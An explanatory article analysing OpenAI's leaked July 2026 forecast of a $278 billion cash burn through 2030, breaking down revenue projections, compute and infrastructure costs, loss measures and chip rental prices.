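# OpenAI's projected $278 billion cash burn through 2030

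## What the July presentation forecast and how it became known

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions and access to its AI models. *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* (Muppidi and Palazzolo) also mentions newer lines of business such as advertising and hardware. As of December 2026, OpenAI is still private and publishes no full accounts, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks and from documents it shows to investors and business partners.

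On September 18, the Financial Times reported on a July 2026 presentation in which OpenAI forecast negative free cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 through 2030. This means OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash over those five years than its business would bring in. It would have to cover the difference from savings, investors or lenders.

OpenAI might have published audited accounts by now, as listed companies must, if it had not put off its stock market listing. It filed confidentially with the US stock market regulator in June 2026 for a listing in the autumn, according to 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that the listing would come in 2027, according to 环球网's *OpenAI预计到2030年累计“烧钱”近2800亿美元* (2026). The major rating agencies do not grade OpenAI's debt, as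 Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, so lenders lack that outside check as well.

### The headline figures

| Item | Period | OpenAI's forecast, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 2026 to 2030, total | minus $278 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2026 to 2030, total | about $856 billion |
| Revenue | 2026 | $36 billion |
| Revenue | 2030 | $350 billion |
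| Revenue | 2026 to 2030, total | $840 billion |

Headlines rounded the first figure to "almost $280 billion". It is a five-year total, about $56 billion a year on average (own calculation), and most of it lay in the future when OpenAI drew up the forecast. It is not a debt or a loss that OpenAI has already made.

Compute and infrastructure, including chips, data centers and electricity, is the largest cost in the plan. At $856 billion, it exceeds five years of projected revenue by $16 billion (own calculation), even before salaries. The revenue forecast already assumes that annual sales grow nearly tenfold between 2026 and 2030.

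### One document, one newspaper

The Financial Times obtained the presentation, and the other accounts trace back to its story. Reuters published a two-sentence item, *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (Dey, 2026), and warned in the second sentence that it could not immediately verify the report. Bloomberg also wrote up the figures and credited the Financial Times. Nine days later, the Ukrainian site Finance.ua published the same numbers in *OpenAI може «спалити» $280 млрд до 2030 року*, working from a summary in Forbes Ukraine. The repeated coverage therefore does not independently confirm the $278 billion figure. Some retellings also introduce small errors. For example, 鲍 spreads the tenfold growth in revenue over six years, although 2026 to 2030 is four.

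Bloomberg corrected its story shortly after publication, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, which does not describe the correction. It probably did not change the $278 billion figure, since Finance.ua still reported that number on September 27 and Dina did on December 2, long after any mistake in it would have come to light. Dey quotes no comment from OpenAI, and the longer accounts by 鲍 and Finance.ua do not report the company confirming or denying the figures. Altman's remark to Fortune was about the timing of the listing.

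环球网 describes the presentation as an internal document, which suggests a plan that OpenAI made for its own use. Stan says more specifically that OpenAI prepared it for a computing deal. If so, its readers were deciding whether to supply OpenAI with computing capacity or help pay for it, and would want to know that OpenAI will need the capacity and have the money. That gives OpenAI a reason to put its future revenue high, but no similar reason to exaggerate its cash deficit, since a large deficit would not help sell the deal. As with any sales document, my guess is that the $350 billion revenue figure is more likely to be too high than too low, and that the $278 billion cash burn is more likely an underestimate.

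The presentation was also two months old when the story appeared. Its figures are similar in size to those in other leaked OpenAI forecasts, which supports them, but they do not match exactly. For instance, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gave a compute projection through 2030 in the same month that is $106 billion below the one in the presentation. Differences in labeling may explain part of such a gap. Stan makes this point about an earlier $600 billion target, which OpenAI described as compute, whereas the July figure covers computing power and infrastructure.

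### What the terms mean

**Free cash flow** is the cash a company receives from running its business, minus the cash it spends on running it and on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. If a taxi firm collects $10 million in fares in a year, pays $8 million for drivers and fuel, and buys $5 million of cars, its free cash flow for that year is minus $3 million.

**Cash burn** is the same quantity when it is negative, written without the minus sign. The taxi firm burns $3 million. According to Dina, OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026.

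Both terms differ from a loss. If the taxi firm's cars last five years, its accountants will charge only $1 million of their price to the first year, and the firm will show a profit of $1 million in a year when it burned $3 million. A loss can also exceed cash burn, because a company that pays its staff partly in shares records a cost even though no cash leaves the bank. If the taxi firm rents its cars, its free cash flow includes only the rent, not the purchase price. This matters a good deal for OpenAI, because partners finance much of the building work.

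**Compute** is the industry's word for the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models, whether owned or rented. For example, the hourly rent for an Nvidia chip in another company's data center is a compute cost.

**Training** is the computation that produces a model, including the experiments that lead up to it. It includes the chip time used for a new GPT model and for a trial version that OpenAI abandoned.

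**Inference** is the computation a finished model performs each time it answers a user or carries out a task. An earlier OpenAI forecast put training and inference together at $665 billion through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. OpenAI pays for training before the model earns any revenue, while inference costs grow as people use the model, including those who use it for free.

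**Annualized revenue** is a recent month's or quarter's revenue, scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has annualized revenue of $12 billion, even if it took in far less in the months before.

Annualized revenue causes the most confusion of all these terms, as happened with OpenAI's figures in the autumn. On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was telling investors its annualized revenue was nearly $50 billion at the end of September. A figure of about $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier. *Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), relays the explanation that investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to compare it with that of its rival Anthropic, which includes sales through cloud partners while OpenAI's does not. Shares in companies that sell AI computing fell on October 8, CoreWeave's by 8 percent and Oracle's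 by 6 percent. The newsletter found no filing from these companies that day or the next that mentioned OpenAI, and it claims only that the falls followed the report.

The $50 billion annualized figure needs to be read with care, because OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized. If September brought in a twelfth of $50 billion, about $4.2 billion, then July and August together brought in about $5.8 billion, and September was more than 40 percent above their monthly average (own calculation). Either sales rose very fast in a few weeks, or OpenAI bases its annualized figure on something other than a calendar month of revenue. In both cases, the $50 billion is compatible with OpenAI's $36 billion forecast for 2026, because the forecast includes the slower months at the start of the year.

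### Forecasts, audited accounts and contracts

The numbers in the July presentation are forecasts based on assumptions that OpenAI's managers chose, and the reports on the presentation mention no outside check. Audited accounts, by contrast, cover a past period, and an independent accountant has tested them against records such as invoices and bank statements.

OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 also became public through a leak. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and shared them with the Financial Times, which confirmed them with people familiar with the matter. OpenAI spent about $34 billion that year, including roughly $19 billion on research and development and a little under $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

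Investor data shared with the Financial Times in November 2025 put OpenAI's spending for that year at $22 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. The audited total is about 55 percent higher (own calculation), although the year was almost over when the newspaper received the estimate. The two totals may not cover the same costs. For instance, the audited one could include pay in shares, and the estimate could leave it out. Readers of the July presentation face the same problem over five years instead of a few weeks, and without notes explaining what each line contains.

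The 2025 accounts also show that OpenAI's losses differ from its cash burn. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* reports a loss of around $38.5 billion for 2025, up from $5.09 billion in 2024, and treats it as the rate at which OpenAI burns cash. That cannot be right if the company spent $34 billion in total and also had revenue. Items outside that spending must account for at least $4.5 billion of the loss, plus an amount equal to the year's revenue (own calculation). Comparing the $38.5 billion loss directly with the projected $278 billion cash burn would therefore be misleading.

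A binding commitment is a contract that obliges a company to pay, and the other side can sue if it doesn't. Under some computing contracts, called "take-or-pay", the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. A forecast creates no such obligation, so nobody can sue OpenAI merely for spending less than $856 billion.

Large totals in official filings can also be uncertain. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building data centers for OpenAI. It reported a backlog of about $439 billion in its registration papers for a stock market listing, but in the same papers it described that figure as "a hypothetical estimate based on management’s assumptions", as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

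The reported figures do not show how much of the $856 billion OpenAI has already signed for. In a blog post quoted by Tom's Hardware, the company described its approach as cautious, saying that "capital is committed in tranches against real demand signals". This would mean that OpenAI signs for capacity in stages and could slow down if sales disappoint. The projected $278 billion cash burn depends heavily on how much of the spending OpenAI can still cancel or postpone. A revenue shortfall adds to the cash burn dollar for dollar if OpenAI is contractually bound to pay for the computing, but it can cut spending it has not yet committed to when it expects less revenue.

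## How revenue, computing costs and other costs add up to the deficit

Projected computing costs exceed revenue by $16 billion, which explains only a small part of the projected $278 billion deficit. The other $262 billion must come from OpenAI's other costs, minus any other cash it receives.

| 2026 to 2030, total | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 840 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −856 |
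| Revenue minus compute (own calculation) | −16 |
| Everything else, net (own calculation) | −262 |
| Free cash flow | −278 |

### What the $262 billion could include

The remaining $262 billion probably includes salaries, advertising, sales staff, offices and lawyers. OpenAI may also pay partners a share of its sales, and it will owe interest on whatever it borrows. Some of the remainder could be due to timing, since cash arrives before OpenAI can count it as revenue when a customer pays for a year in advance, and afterward when a customer pays late. The $262 billion excludes pay in shares, which takes no cash.

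OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show roughly how large these costs are. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) lists them line by line, with the part of each that went to Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI.

| 2025, billions of dollars | Total | To Microsoft | To everyone else (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue (delivering the product) | 7.50 | 6.05 | 1.45 |
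| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | 8.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | 5.20 |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 | 1.53 |
| Total | 33.98 | 17.21 | 16.77 |

Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion most likely paid for training. If the whole Microsoft bill was for compute, and OpenAI bought no compute elsewhere, its other costs were about $16.8 billion. But OpenAI also rents from other cloud companies, and part of the Microsoft bill may have been a share of sales.

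Starting from $16.8 billion, other costs would have to grow about 41 percent a year to total $262 billion over the five years, reaching about $93 billion in 2030 (own calculation). That seems believable for a company that plans to increase its sales nearly tenfold between 2026 and 2030, but it assumes large economies of scale. Other costs were $1.28 per dollar of revenue in 2025 and would average 31 cents under the plan. The true starting point is probably somewhat lower than $16.8 billion, since the 2025 accounts include pay in shares.

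### Why $262 billion is not a clean figure

Subtracting costs from revenue gives the deficit only if all the totals measure cash over the same years. The compute total may include more than the cash that OpenAI itself pays by the end of 2030.

Suppose a partner spends $10 billion on a data center and rents it to OpenAI from 2029 for $1.5 billion a year. By the end of 2030, OpenAI will have paid $3 billion. If "compute and infrastructure" means rent, both the compute total and the cash burn include that $3 billion. If it means the cost of facilities built for OpenAI, the compute total includes the full $10 billion, of which $7 billion is not in the cash burn.

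The general rule is simple. Let D be the part of the $856 billion that OpenAI will not have paid in cash by the end of 2030. Then:

other costs, net = 278 + 840 − (856 − D) = 262 + D

Every dollar of compute that somebody else pays for, or that OpenAI pays for after 2030, therefore adds a dollar to the other costs needed to explain the same deficit. D could be large, since by November 2025 OpenAI's data center partners were on course to owe almost $100 billion in debt tied to the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025).

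D probably has a limit, though. If it were $300 billion, other costs would have to total $562 billion. Starting from the same $16.8 billion, they would need to grow about 72 percent a year and reach roughly $250 billion in 2030 alone (own calculation). It is hard to see what OpenAI would spend that much on, apart from compute. So most of the $856 billion is probably cash that OpenAI expects to pay by the end of 2030, even if partners pay for the buildings first.

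Deposits have the opposite effect. If OpenAI pays in 2030 for capacity it will use in 2031, the payment adds to the 2030 cash burn, but a compute total that counts capacity only when OpenAI uses it would exclude the payment. Some of the $262 billion would then be spending on computing.

The reports on the presentation do not define the categories either. "Infrastructure" might include power plants, chips that OpenAI designs itself, or the engineers who run its data centers. Revenue is similarly unclear because OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through partners (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The partner's share of those sales appears in neither revenue nor costs, so the $262 billion can include payments to partners only where OpenAI counts the full sale and then pays the partner a share.

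### The path of revenue

The revenue figures in the presentation imply that OpenAI expects faster growth in the early years and slower growth later. At a constant rate, revenue would have to grow about 77 percent a year to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. The five-year total would then be $760 billion, which is $80 billion less than OpenAI forecasts.

How much faster depends on how growth is spread over the years. If the growth rate never rises from one year to the next, as is usual as a company gets larger, revenue in 2027 has to be between about $69 billion and $90 billion. The table shows the two extremes.

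| Billions of dollars (own calculation) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth of 77 percent | 36 | 64 | 112 | 198 | 350 | 760 |
| Growth of 92 percent for three years, then 38 percent | 36 | 69 | 132 | 253 | 350 | 840 |
| Growth of 150 percent in 2027, then 57 percent a year | 36 | 90 | 141 | 223 | 350 | 840 |

OpenAI's newer forecast for 2027 is about $105 billion, which is above this range. Either the company has become more optimistic about next year since July, or it expects growth to dip and then recover.

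If OpenAI grew at an even pace, it could hit its $350 billion target for 2030 and still burn more cash than it forecast. With $80 billion less revenue and unchanged costs, the cash burn would be $358 billion instead of $278 billion (own calculation). In practice, costs that are not fixed by contract would fall too, since OpenAI would compute fewer answers if it sold less.

The starting point, $36 billion in revenue for 2026, at least looks about right. Revenue grew 18 percent to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, so it must have been about $5.7 billion in the first. With $10 billion in the third, the total was $22.4 billion, leaving $13.6 billion for the fourth (own calculation). Annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of September, or $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI would need only modest further growth. By December, it was forecasting $35 billion for the year, according to Dina,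 which would require $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter.

### Three measures of loss

Actual results for 2026 come mostly as losses, and news stories use several kinds of loss without always separating them.

The smallest loss figure is the adjusted operating loss, which excludes pay in shares. It was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of about $10 billion, according to documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. Pay in shares was another $2.6 billion, according to the same newspaper, as cited in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Together they make an operating loss of about $13.5 billion. The Financial Times separately reported the same total, although both newspapers' figures may come from what OpenAI told investors that week.

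The net loss also includes items outside the business itself, such as interest and changes in the value of investors' claims on the company. In 2025 OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion, but its net loss was $60.35 billion, mostly because of a $41.55 billion charge on convertible interests and warrants, which are rights that investors can turn into shares. When OpenAI's valuation rises, these rights become more valuable, and accountants record the increase as a loss even though OpenAI has paid nobody. The accounts then assign $21.8 billion of the net loss to other owners within the group, which leaves the $38.5 billion reported in headlines. This last step only divides the loss among owners, although Zitron describes it as removing costs.

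The operating loss is the most useful of the three for judging the business. Paying staff in shares is a real cost to existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company, and OpenAI would probably have to pay staff more cash if it stopped. The net loss for 2025 mainly reflects a higher valuation.

### How the loss grew while the margin improved

OpenAI's adjusted operating margin (adjusted operating result divided by revenue) improved from minus 150 percent in the second quarter to minus 109 percent in the third, but the loss rose by $0.8 billion.

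| Billions of dollars | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.7 | 10.0 | +3.3 |
| Costs without pay in shares (own calculation) | 16.8 | 20.9 | +4.1 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 10.1 | 10.9 | +0.8 |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 | −$0.41 |

Revenue grew 49 percent and costs grew 24 percent, so the loss shrank relative to sales. The loss still grew in dollars because costs started at two and a half times revenue and therefore rose by a larger amount. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) also distinguishes between the loss per dollar of sales and the loss in dollars.

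Each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra cost (own calculation). If that ratio held as revenue grew, the margin would improve toward minus 24 percent, but the loss would keep growing. OpenAI can reduce its loss only when an extra dollar of revenue adds less than a dollar of cost. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, especially since OpenAI has to pay for new computing capacity before customers use it.

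Comparisons with earlier years should use the margin that includes pay in shares. On that basis, OpenAI lost $2.37 per dollar of revenue in 2024, $1.60 in 2025 and $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026 (own calculation). The loss per dollar still fell after 2025, but by less than the difference between $1.60 and the adjusted $1.09, which excludes pay in shares.

### Why none of these losses is the cash burn

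金融界 warns that operating losses and cash outflows are separate measures. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $20.9 billion. Excluding restructuring charges and other non-cash items, the loss was $8 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Asianet Newsable. This suggests that roughly $13 billion of the operating loss did not involve spending cash that year (own calculation). The $8 billion may not equal the cash burn either, since OpenAI may also have bought equipment.

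Stock compensation explains part of the gap. *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg) lists it among the large non-cash expenses in the first half of 2025, when OpenAI burned $2.5 billion on revenue of about $4.3 billion. Unpaid bills may also contribute, because a service counts as a cost when OpenAI receives it, even if OpenAI pays months later. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025. Delaying payment lowers one year's cash burn and raises the next year's.

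The adjusted operating loss comes closest to cash burn because it leaves out pay in shares, but it also leaves out equipment purchases, deposits, interest and changes in unpaid bills. The two are similar in size for 2026, though they may diverge later. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts cash burn at an average of $11.25 billion a quarter, compared with adjusted operating losses of $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third.

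OpenAI's cash burn has recently risen relative to revenue, even as its operating margin has improved. The company burned 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, and its December forecast for 2026 implies about $1.29 (own calculation). The most likely explanation is that OpenAI now has to pay a larger share of its costs in cash, or pay for capacity earlier. The 2026 burn is also about 80 percent higher than OpenAI had expected, so its managers seem to have misjudged either their spending or its timing. A better operating margin in the next quarterly results would therefore not show that OpenAI is on track to keep its cash burn within $278 billion.

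### Whether compute "outpaces" revenue

OpenAI's planned spending on compute and infrastructure exceeds its projected revenue by about 2 percent over five years, but it appears to grow more slowly than revenue. In 2025 OpenAI's Microsoft bill alone was $1.32 for each dollar of revenue, while the plan averages $1.02 for all compute and infrastructure (own calculation). Some of the Microsoft bill may not have been for compute, but OpenAI also had other computing suppliers that year. The headline of Shilov (2026), *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, describes a "compute tab" that "outpaces tenfold revenue surge", which is accurate for the five-year totals but wrongly suggests that compute spending grows faster than revenue.

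Because total revenue and total computing costs are so close, if computing costs far exceed revenue in the early years, revenue would have to exceed computing costs later. For example, if computing costs exceed revenue by $50 billion in 2026 and 2027 combined, revenue must exceed computing costs by $34 billion over the following three years.

The totals don't show whether OpenAI could cover its costs in 2030, and 鲍 and Stan give no yearly figures for compute. Yearly compute spending of $50 billion, $120 billion, $180 billion, $226 billion and $280 billion would add up to $856 billion and leave $70 billion of 2030 revenue for other costs, so OpenAI might be close to covering its costs that year. Spending of $40 billion, $80 billion, $146 billion, $230 billion and $360 billion has the same total, but compute would then cost $10 billion more than OpenAI earned in 2030, and the company would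 still need large amounts of outside money.

In an earlier forecast from 2026, which resembled the first case, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027 but to have a positive cash flow of $39 billion in 2030, according to The Decoder. The July presentation projects higher total computing costs, so it may not include a surplus in 2030, but a five-year deficit of $278 billion does not rule one out.

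## What the computing money buys

Training and inference need similar chips, but only inference costs rise with use. Managers choose the size of a training run in advance, and it costs the same whether a million or a billion people go on to use the model.

OpenAI could in principle double its sales without spending any more on training, just as a drug company could sell more of its existing drugs without doing more research. But OpenAI's competitors keep releasing better models, so it would probably lose customers if it stopped training.

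### What one answer costs

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Leaving aside the text it has to read, the cost of a task is roughly:

cost = tokens written × chip time per token × hourly rent of the chip ÷ share of the time the chip is busy

A larger model needs more arithmetic, and so more chip time, for each token. A model that reasons at length before answering writes more tokens. A better chip takes less time over each one. The cost per token also depends on how heavily the chips are used, because OpenAI pays for rented chips even overnight, when demand is lower.

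Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and can generate 5,000 tokens a second, or 18 million an hour. (These are round numbers for illustration, not OpenAI's.) A million tokens then cost about 17 cents if the chip is always busy, and 33 cents if it is busy half the time. At half load, a 500-token answer costs less than a fiftieth of a cent, while an AI agent that works on a software project for hours and generates 5 million tokens costs $1.67, as much as 10,000 such answers. OpenAI's inference bill therefore depends much more on what users ask for than on how many users there are.

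### The split between research and serving customers

The breakdown of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in the 2025 accounts is the best evidence of actual spending. In the best forecast, from early 2026, training accounts for nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion compute total, The Decoder reports.

| Billions of dollars | Training and research | Serving users | Training share (own calculation) |
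|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to Microsoft, 2025 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 64 percent |
| Forecast for 2026 to 2030 | 440 | 225 | 66 percent |

The two rows agree closely, although the first covers only one supplier and relies on accounting categories. In *OpenAI*, an analyst note from the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) also describes the Microsoft payments as spending on compute for training and inference.

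OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder, partly because demand exceeded expectations and OpenAI had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. The audited cost of revenue less than tripled, from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion, but it also includes costs other than compute. If those other costs stayed flat at about $1 billion, inference costs quadrupled from $1.6 billion to $6.5 billion (own calculation), which is close to the $6 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for inference. Revenue grew about three and a half times over the same period, so serving customers became slightly more expensive per dollar of sales.

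### The training forecast for 2028 to 2030

In spring 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on compute for AI research in 2028. Other outlets repeated the figure, and one seems to have introduced an error in the projection for 2030. Briefly's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030*, a summary of a Fast Company article, reports that spending on research compute will be slightly higher in 2029 and then fall "below $100 million in 2030".

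The article's figure for 2030 should almost certainly be $100 billion, since a fall of more than 99.9 percent in one year would mean that OpenAI had all but stopped developing models. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. If "slightly higher" means about $123 billion in 2029, the first four years add up to $341 billion, which leaves $99 billion of The Decoder's $440 billion total for 2030 (own calculation).

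| Billions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, early 2026 forecast | 32 | 65 | 121 | about 123 | about 99 |

Even with the correction, the forecast for training costs is strange. They roughly double in each of the first two years, stop growing, then fall by a fifth. OpenAI may expect cheaper chips or fewer experiments, but the published accounts of the forecast don't include a reason. If training compute instead grew 30 percent a year after 2028, it would cost about $140 billion more over 2029 and 2030 (own calculation), which is about half of the projected $278 billion cash burn. Under the forecast, OpenAI would also have to hold back its training spending just as its revenue was growing fastest, and hope that its rivals did the same.

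By 2030, inference would cost nearly as much as training. In the same forecast, OpenAI expected a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product) of between 52 and 67 percent in the coming years. At 67 percent, and using Briefly's figure of $275 billion for 2030 revenue, delivery would cost about $91 billion (own calculation).

No such split has been published for the July presentation. If training again takes two thirds of the $856 billion, it will cost about $570 billion, and without that expense OpenAI would have a surplus of nearly $300 billion over the five years (own calculation). Rolfes reports that OpenAI projects breaking even in 2026 if training costs are left out. Leaving them out fits how the company sees itself, as a profitable service with a very large research budget, but it makes the business look stronger than it is if customers stay only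 because the models keep improving.

OpenAI also can't cut all of its training spending at will, because it rents computing capacity for years at a time. If it cancels a training run, it still owes rent on the chips, though it can use much of that capacity to run models for users instead.

### What a gigawatt costs to build

The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw, because power is easier to compare than chips that change every year. OpenAI's plans in the autumn of 2025 came to about 20 gigawatts at a reported cost of about $1 trillion, or about $50 billion per gigawatt.

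Chips, servers and networking usually make up most of the build cost. The table is based on the assumptions that they account for 70 percent of it and last five years, that buildings, cooling and electrical equipment last 20 years, that electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour, and that the owner pays 8 percent interest on an average of half the build cost.

| One gigawatt (own calculation) | To build, billions of dollars | Per year, billions of dollars |
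|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 35 | 7.0 |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | 15 | 0.8 |
| Electricity, running at full power all year | none | 0.6 |
| Interest | none | 2.0 |
| Total | 50 | 10.4 |

Electricity is only about 6 percent of the yearly cost. A data center owner would pay double for power to open a year earlier, because $35 billion of chips lose value whether or not they are plugged in. How long the chips last matters far more than the price of power. If they are worth running for only four years, the yearly cost rises by $1.75 billion.

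### What a gigawatt costs to rent

OpenAI mostly rents its computing capacity, so contract prices are a better guide to what it spends. Its agreement with Amazon is now worth $138 billion over eight years and includes 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, according to 鲍 and 张 in *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*.

Dividing $138 billion by eight years and 2 gigawatts gives a price of $8.6 billion per gigawatt per year. But Amazon cannot deliver all 2 gigawatts on the first day. If the capacity arrives evenly over the first four years, OpenAI gets 12 gigawatt-years (one gigawatt for one year) instead of 16, and the price rises to $11.5 billion. The contract also pays for other computing, however. Perhaps only the $100 billion added to the original $38 billion agreement pays for the Trainium capacity, in which case the price is $8.3 billion.

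The Oracle contracts imply a similar price. Tunguz, an investor who has modeled OpenAI's commitments, spreads a $300 billion Oracle contract into payments of $60 billion a year. 鲍 and 张 put OpenAI's contracted capacity with Oracle at 6 gigawatts. Dividing the annual payment by that capacity gives $10 billion per gigawatt-year. If some of the 6 gigawatts belongs to other contracts, the true price is higher.

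OpenAI's past spending provides a rougher check. According to the newsletter Think Intelligence, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, and the company paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025. That is $9 billion per gigawatt-year if 1.9 gigawatts was the 2025 average, or $14 billion if it was the year-end level (own calculation).

### How much $856 billion might rent

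At $10 billion per gigawatt-year, $856 billion rents about 86 gigawatt-years. The table spreads them over the five years using the previous section's first illustrative spending path, in which compute costs $280 billion in 2030.

| Own calculation | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending, billions of dollars | 50 | 120 | 180 | 226 | 280 |
| Average capacity, gigawatts | 5 | 12 | 18 | 23 | 28 |

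At prices of $8 billion and $14 billion per gigawatt, the 2030 figure would be 35 and 20 gigawatts. In all of these cases, OpenAI would be running at least ten times its 2025 capacity. At full capacity, 28 gigawatts is around 6 percent of average US electricity use today, although some of OpenAI's data centers will be in other countries.

The estimate is based on OpenAI spending the whole $856 billion on rent. Any money it spent on buying chips or buildings instead would get it less capacity by 2030, but it would still own them afterward. If OpenAI spent the full amount on construction at $50 billion per gigawatt, it could build about 17 gigawatts.

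### OpenAI's own chip

In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom presented Jalapeño, an inference chip, and promised substantially better performance per watt than the best existing chips. They plan to start deploying it by the end of 2026 with partners such as Microsoft, according to ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes the further details OpenAI gave at an industry conference in August. In a very low-precision number format, Jalapeño performs up to 13.4 quadrillion operations a second and draws 700 watts. Nvidia's flagship, Blackwell Ultra, performs 15 quadrillion but draws 1,400 watts. On paper, Jalapeño does about 80 percent more arithmetic per watt (own calculation). The numbers come from OpenAI, based on chips in its laboratories, and real workloads seldom reach any chip's peak rate. Tom's Hardware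 also doubts that such low precision is enough for training, so Jalapeño may not reduce training costs, the larger part of the compute bill.

Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in its 2027 financial year, 鲍 and 张 report. If each gigawatt did 80 percent more work at the same yearly cost, OpenAI could do without about one gigawatt of other capacity and save about $10 billion a year (own calculation). Even this near-best case would save less than a tenth of the 2027 compute spending in the table. The savings could grow large by 2029 or 2030 if OpenAI deploys later versions much more widely. In early December OpenAI was in talks to put Jalapeño chips in an SB Energy data center, according to a headline in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

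Performance per watt is worth more to OpenAI than the savings on its small electricity bill. When a company cannot get more power, chips that do twice the work per watt add as much computing capacity as a second data center would.

### Cheaper inference

OpenAI can also reduce the cost of each answer with software, such as by sending easy questions to a small model or keeping its chips busier. Its forecasts already include much of this saving. Its gross margin was 33 percent in 2025, against a target of 46 percent, so it spent 67 cents to deliver each dollar of revenue. Margins of 52 to 67 percent would lower that to between 33 and 48 cents (own calculation). Cheaper inference would reduce the projected cash burn only if the savings exceeded those already in the forecasts.

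Customers may get much of the benefit of falling computing costs. OpenAI has cut its prices sharply to win business customers from Anthropic and from low-cost open-weight models, according to 鲍. If the cost and price of an answer both halve, OpenAI has to sell twice as many answers to earn the same revenue, and would spend as much on computing as before.

### What could raise the bill

Agents are the most likely cause of higher inference costs. A chatbot user can read only so many answers in a day, which limits how much compute they use. Agents don't have this limit, and one customer can run many at once. When customers pay by the token, OpenAI's revenue rises with the cost, but under a fixed-price monthly subscription, OpenAI bears the extra cost itself until it raises the price or limits use.

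A shortage of computing capacity raises its price as well as holding back sales. OpenAI found this out in 2025, when it had to buy at short notice, and recent rental prices show how expensive that can be. SpaceX, which rents out AI data centers, was charging about $15 an hour for each Nvidia Blackwell chip in a small cluster until November 2026, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt runs 500,000 of them, and $10 billion per gigawatt-year is only about $2.30 per chip-hour (own calculation). Small clusters always cost more than bulk contracts, and the estimate could easily be off by half. Still, OpenAI would pay several times its usual price for any capacity it had failed to order years ahead, which gives it a strong reason to order too much.

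### Is compute still scarce?

In September OpenAI still felt "very short" of compute, according to an unnamed person familiar with its figures. 鲍 and 张 cite the quote from the New York Times's DealBook. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said around the same time that supply met only about 70 percent of demand. Both companies had reasons to talk up the shortage, since OpenAI was looking for money to pay for more capacity and Nvidia sells the chips.

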